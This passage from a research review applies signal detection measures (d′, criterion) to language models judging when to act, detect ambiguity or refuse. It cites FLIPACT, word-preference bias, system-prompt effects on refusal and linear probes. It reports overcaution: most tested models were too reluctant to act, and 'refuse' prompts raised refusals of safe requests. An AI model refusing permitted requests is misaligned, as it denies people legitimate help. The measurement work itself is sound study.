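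The rules made Claude Opus 5 much better at telling faulty cells from sound ones without changing its readiness to report faults. GPT-5.6 Sol also improved, but part of its rise to a 90% hit rate came from a lower threshold for reporting faults. With the rules, GPT-5.6 Sol had a higher hit rate than Claude but a lower d′. The gains may not carry over to requirements other than the 13 the rules were based on.

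### FLIPACT: the same tool in opposite situations

Re-scoring is limited because *c* depends on the midpoint between a benchmark's own faulty and sound items, so a *c* of 0 on one benchmark isn't the same threshold as on another. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, built FLIPACT to provide a common scale. It tests whether a model recognises when to act, not whether it can find faults in a text. Each question describes a situation and asks whether using a certain tool would be wise.

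The questions come in matched sets of four:

| Situation | Humidifier | Industrial dehumidifier |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Very dry room | Yes (+2) | No (−3) |
| Dangerously wet room | No (−2) | Yes (+3) |

All four questions require the same knowledge of what the two machines do. Each machine is right in one room and wrong in the other, so a model can't succeed by favouring a machine or reacting to the word "dangerously".

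The numbers in brackets are the evidence for acting. If *v* is how far the room is from normal and *m* is the tool's effect, then:

Evidence = |*v*| − |*v* + *m*|

The very dry room has a *v* of −2 and the humidifier has an *m* of +2. Using the humidifier brings the room to 0, an improvement of 2. The dehumidifier has an *m* of −3 and would take the room to −5, making it worse by 3. The correct answer is yes whenever the evidence is above 0. Two language models estimated what each tool does, but all the answers come from this rule.

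Dong and colleagues put 1,880 such questions to 44 open models with up to 70 billion parameters. For each model they fitted a curve:

P(Yes) = 1 / (1 + exp(−*a*(evidence − *τ*)))

The slope, *a*, measures sensitivity. The criterion, *τ*, is the level of evidence at which the model answers yes half the time, so a positive *τ* means it is biased against acting.

Sensitivity generally increased with size within a family. For Qwen3, *a* rose from 0.34 at 4 billion parameters to 0.58 at 32 billion. The criterion depended less on size. Two 24-billion-parameter versions of Mistral Small had criteria of +2.18 and −1.10. Of the 21 models whose criterion Dong and colleagues could estimate well with reasoning turned off, 18 were too reluctant.

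Reasoning raised sensitivity only in models with 4 billion parameters or fewer. In several larger models, it mainly increased willingness to act. Someone looking only at the share of correct actions might mistake this willingness for better understanding.

The evidence scale worked less well than the matched questions. Models responded to whether a tool would help or harm, but hardly at all to how much. They also approved slight overshoots, which leave the situation no better, almost as often as helpful actions. In 9 of the 21 models, the share of yes answers stayed below half at every level of evidence, so *τ* is an extrapolation for those models. Its sign and rank are more reliable than its exact value.

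### A preference for the word "No"

A model may also seem reluctant because it tends to answer "No" regardless of the question. To check this, Dong and colleagues reversed the question for 16 models, for example by asking "Is using the tool a mistake?" A model that responds to the content should now answer "Yes" where it previously answered "No".

Three Qwen3.5 models and GLM-4-32B mostly said no both times. Let *t* be a model's real threshold for acting and *b* its preference for "No". The preference makes the model look more reluctant under the original wording and more eager under the reversed one:

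*τ* (original wording) = *t* + *b*

*τ* (reversed wording) = *t* − *b*

For GLM-4-32B, *τ* was 2.56 with the original wording and averaged −4.28 with the reversed wordings, which gives a *t* of −0.86 and a *b* of 3.42. The −4.28 is imprecise because it is outside the range of the evidence scores. Nearly all of the model's apparent reluctance was a preference for one word. The other 12 models remained reluctant after this correction.

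In tests of ambiguity, models can instead report faults too readily. *Trick or Neat* (Karamolegkou, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) asked four small models whether sentences were ambiguous, using eight prompts that varied the answer words and their order. Gemma did best on sentences with ambiguous grammar, but only because it said yes to almost everything and about half of those sentences were ambiguous. Yang and colleagues asked only whether ambiguity was present. If they also asked whether each description was clear, they could see how much of Claude 3.5's *c* of −1.71 was a preference for one answer.

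### What carries over to faulty specifications

Dong and colleagues compared FLIPACT with four other benchmarks that test when a model should act. The table shows correlations across 18 models.

| Benchmark | What counts as acting | Sensitivity | Criterion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BFCL | Calling a function | 0.70 | 0.51 |
| QuestBench | Saying there is enough information to solve the task | 0.69 | −0.02 |
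| When2Call | Calling a tool instead of asking, declining or answering | 0.67 | −0.01 |
| When2Tool | Saying the task needs a tool | 0.02 | 0.19 |

QuestBench is the closest to a test of specifications, because half of its tasks are missing a necessary fact. Models that were good at judging tools also tended to be good at recognising these incomplete tasks. But a model's reluctance to use a tool did not predict its readiness to say that information was missing. The criterion correlation on BFCL falls to 0.21 without three of the models.

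The matched design should work for contradictions too. For example, the requirements "Print the label in English" and "Print the label in French" could each be paired with two specifications, one that requires English throughout and one that requires French. Each requirement would fit one specification and contradict the other. Odd wording, or traces of the model that wrote the fault, would then not help a model find the contradictions, because every sentence would appear equally often in sound and faulty items.

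Grading the evidence is harder. For two readings of a programming task, researchers could grade it by the share of inputs on which the resulting programs differ. But a rare difference may matter more than a common one, and no rule can compute whether a reading is plausible. FLIPACT's questions are also short, a sentence or two about everyday objects, so its results don't show how a model would handle a 50-page specification.

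Dong and colleagues also changed the criterion directly. They added a fixed pattern to a model's internal activity as it answered, then trained the model to behave the same way without it. This made four models more likely to act, with no significant change in their sensitivity. The shift carried over to six other benchmarks, where it generally raised accuracy if the model had been too reluctant to act and lowered it if the model had been too eager.

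Training the models on correct answers instead raised accuracy on new FLIPACT questions by 17 to 24 percentage points, but the gain in sensitivity didn't carry over to other benchmarks. Both results are reasons for caution about training models to ask questions. ClarifyCoder's higher asking rate after training could reflect better detection, a lower threshold for asking, or familiarity with one style of faulty problem.

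### System prompts and the threshold for refusing

Changing the wording of a system prompt can move the threshold without any training. In *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026) studied refusals of unsafe requests, counting a refused unsafe request as a hit and a refused safe one as a false alarm. They tested 13 models with eight kinds of system prompt, such as instructions to answer, refuse or clarify, each written at three levels of detail.

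All 13 models refused more readily with the "refuse" prompts (average *c* of 0.30) than with the "answer" prompts (0.55). At their typical d′ of about 2.4, this shift would raise refusals of unsafe requests from roughly 74% to 81%, and refusals of safe ones from 4% to 7%. More detailed prompts also lowered *c*, from 0.51 for vague instructions to 0.36 for explicit ones with a fallback rule, while d′ barely changed (2.36 against 2.41).

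The kind of prompt accounted for 29% of the otherwise unexplained variation in *c*, but only 8% of that in d′. This contrast may arise partly because *c* is half a sum and d′ is a full difference, so *c* has half the standard error and a shift of the same size is easier to detect in it. The largest published differences between kinds of prompt were similar for the two measures (0.25 for *c* and 0.21 for d′). Stronger evidence of a real contrast is that *c* moved in the same direction in every model, while the changes in d′ varied.

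If the same holds for faulty specifications, an instruction to "look carefully for ambiguity" may produce more reports without making them more accurate. Gupta and Tanwisuth didn't test this. Their "clarify" prompts raised the share of responses classed as clarification from 32% to 47%. However, Gupta and Tanwisuth didn't measure whether the extra questions went to the requests that needed them, and they counted clarification as non-refusal when calculating d′ and *c*.

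The classification is uncertain. The judge, a small Llama model, was given only the responses, and one human rater agreed with 72 of 105 final labels. The three strongest models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, answered only 28 to 30 requests per prompt, so the results provide little evidence about each one individually.

### Choosing between two sentences

A test can avoid the threshold by asking the model which of two texts is more ambiguous. Mo, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Chinese Ambiguity Understanding in Large Language Models*, used both formats on 12 small and medium-sized models. Their collection has 5,712 short Chinese sentences and phrases, 2,414 of them ambiguous.

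When asked yes or no whether an item was ambiguous, Gemma 3 4B and Qwen3-4B were right 42.5% and 42.7% of the time. They called nearly everything ambiguous, and doing so every time would have scored 42.3%. In the paired test, the same two models had the highest F1 scores. That test revealed a slight sensitivity that their yes-or-no results had hidden, but they still chose correctly only about 55% of the time, equivalent to a d′ of less than 0.2.

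The paired format can also introduce bias, because a model may tend to pick whichever sentence comes first. Mo and colleagues ran each pair in both orders, which stops this tendency from raising the score, but a model that always picks the first sentence will still score 50% regardless of how many faults it notices. Asking models to reason step by step improved most results in both formats.

Comparing paired sentences doesn't guarantee that a model is responding to the ambiguity either. On another Chinese collection, nine of the 12 models picked the sentence labelled clear, not the one labelled ambiguous, more than half the time. Those nine must have reacted to some other difference between the sentences, or understood ambiguity differently from the people who wrote the labels.

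### Reading ambiguity from internal activity

Researchers can also look for ambiguity inside a model without relying on its output. Karamolegkou and colleagues did this with variants of "The man saw the woman with the telescope," which can mean that the man looked through the telescope or that the woman had it. Replacing "telescope" with "binoculars" keeps both readings, while "dress" leaves only one that is plausible.

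Researchers recorded the numbers that represent each word inside the model and trained a linear probe, a simple statistical classifier, to predict from those numbers whether the sentence was ambiguous. On 142 variants, the probe was right at least 90% of the time when it used the numbers for the last noun or the final punctuation. When asked directly about sentences with ambiguous grammar, Llama 3 and Gemma, the two models shown in the probe results, were right 46% and 53% of the time.

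The gap suggests that a model can hold relevant information that its answers don't reflect. But the comparison favours the probe, which learned its threshold between ambiguous and clear from labelled examples, while the models had to choose their own. A fairer comparison would calculate the AUC from the probability each model gives to "Yes", as Dong and colleagues did when they checked that their training had left sensitivity unchanged.

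The probe may not have detected ambiguity. In these variants, the last noun largely determines the label, so a probe that recognises optical instruments would do well without representing two readings. The probe also reached 60–70% on the first noun, even though these models process text from left to right and their representation of that noun can't contain anything about the last one. It must have picked up other patterns in the set, so 60–70% is a better baseline than 50%.

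Karamolegkou and colleagues also suggest that the models had memorised some of the original sentences, many of which are available online. Training a probe on some sentence patterns and testing it on others would show whether it had found a general signal of ambiguity. Nobody has yet shown that such a signal exists for a requirement like the one about the water level in the tank, where the second reading depends on knowing that the level varies.
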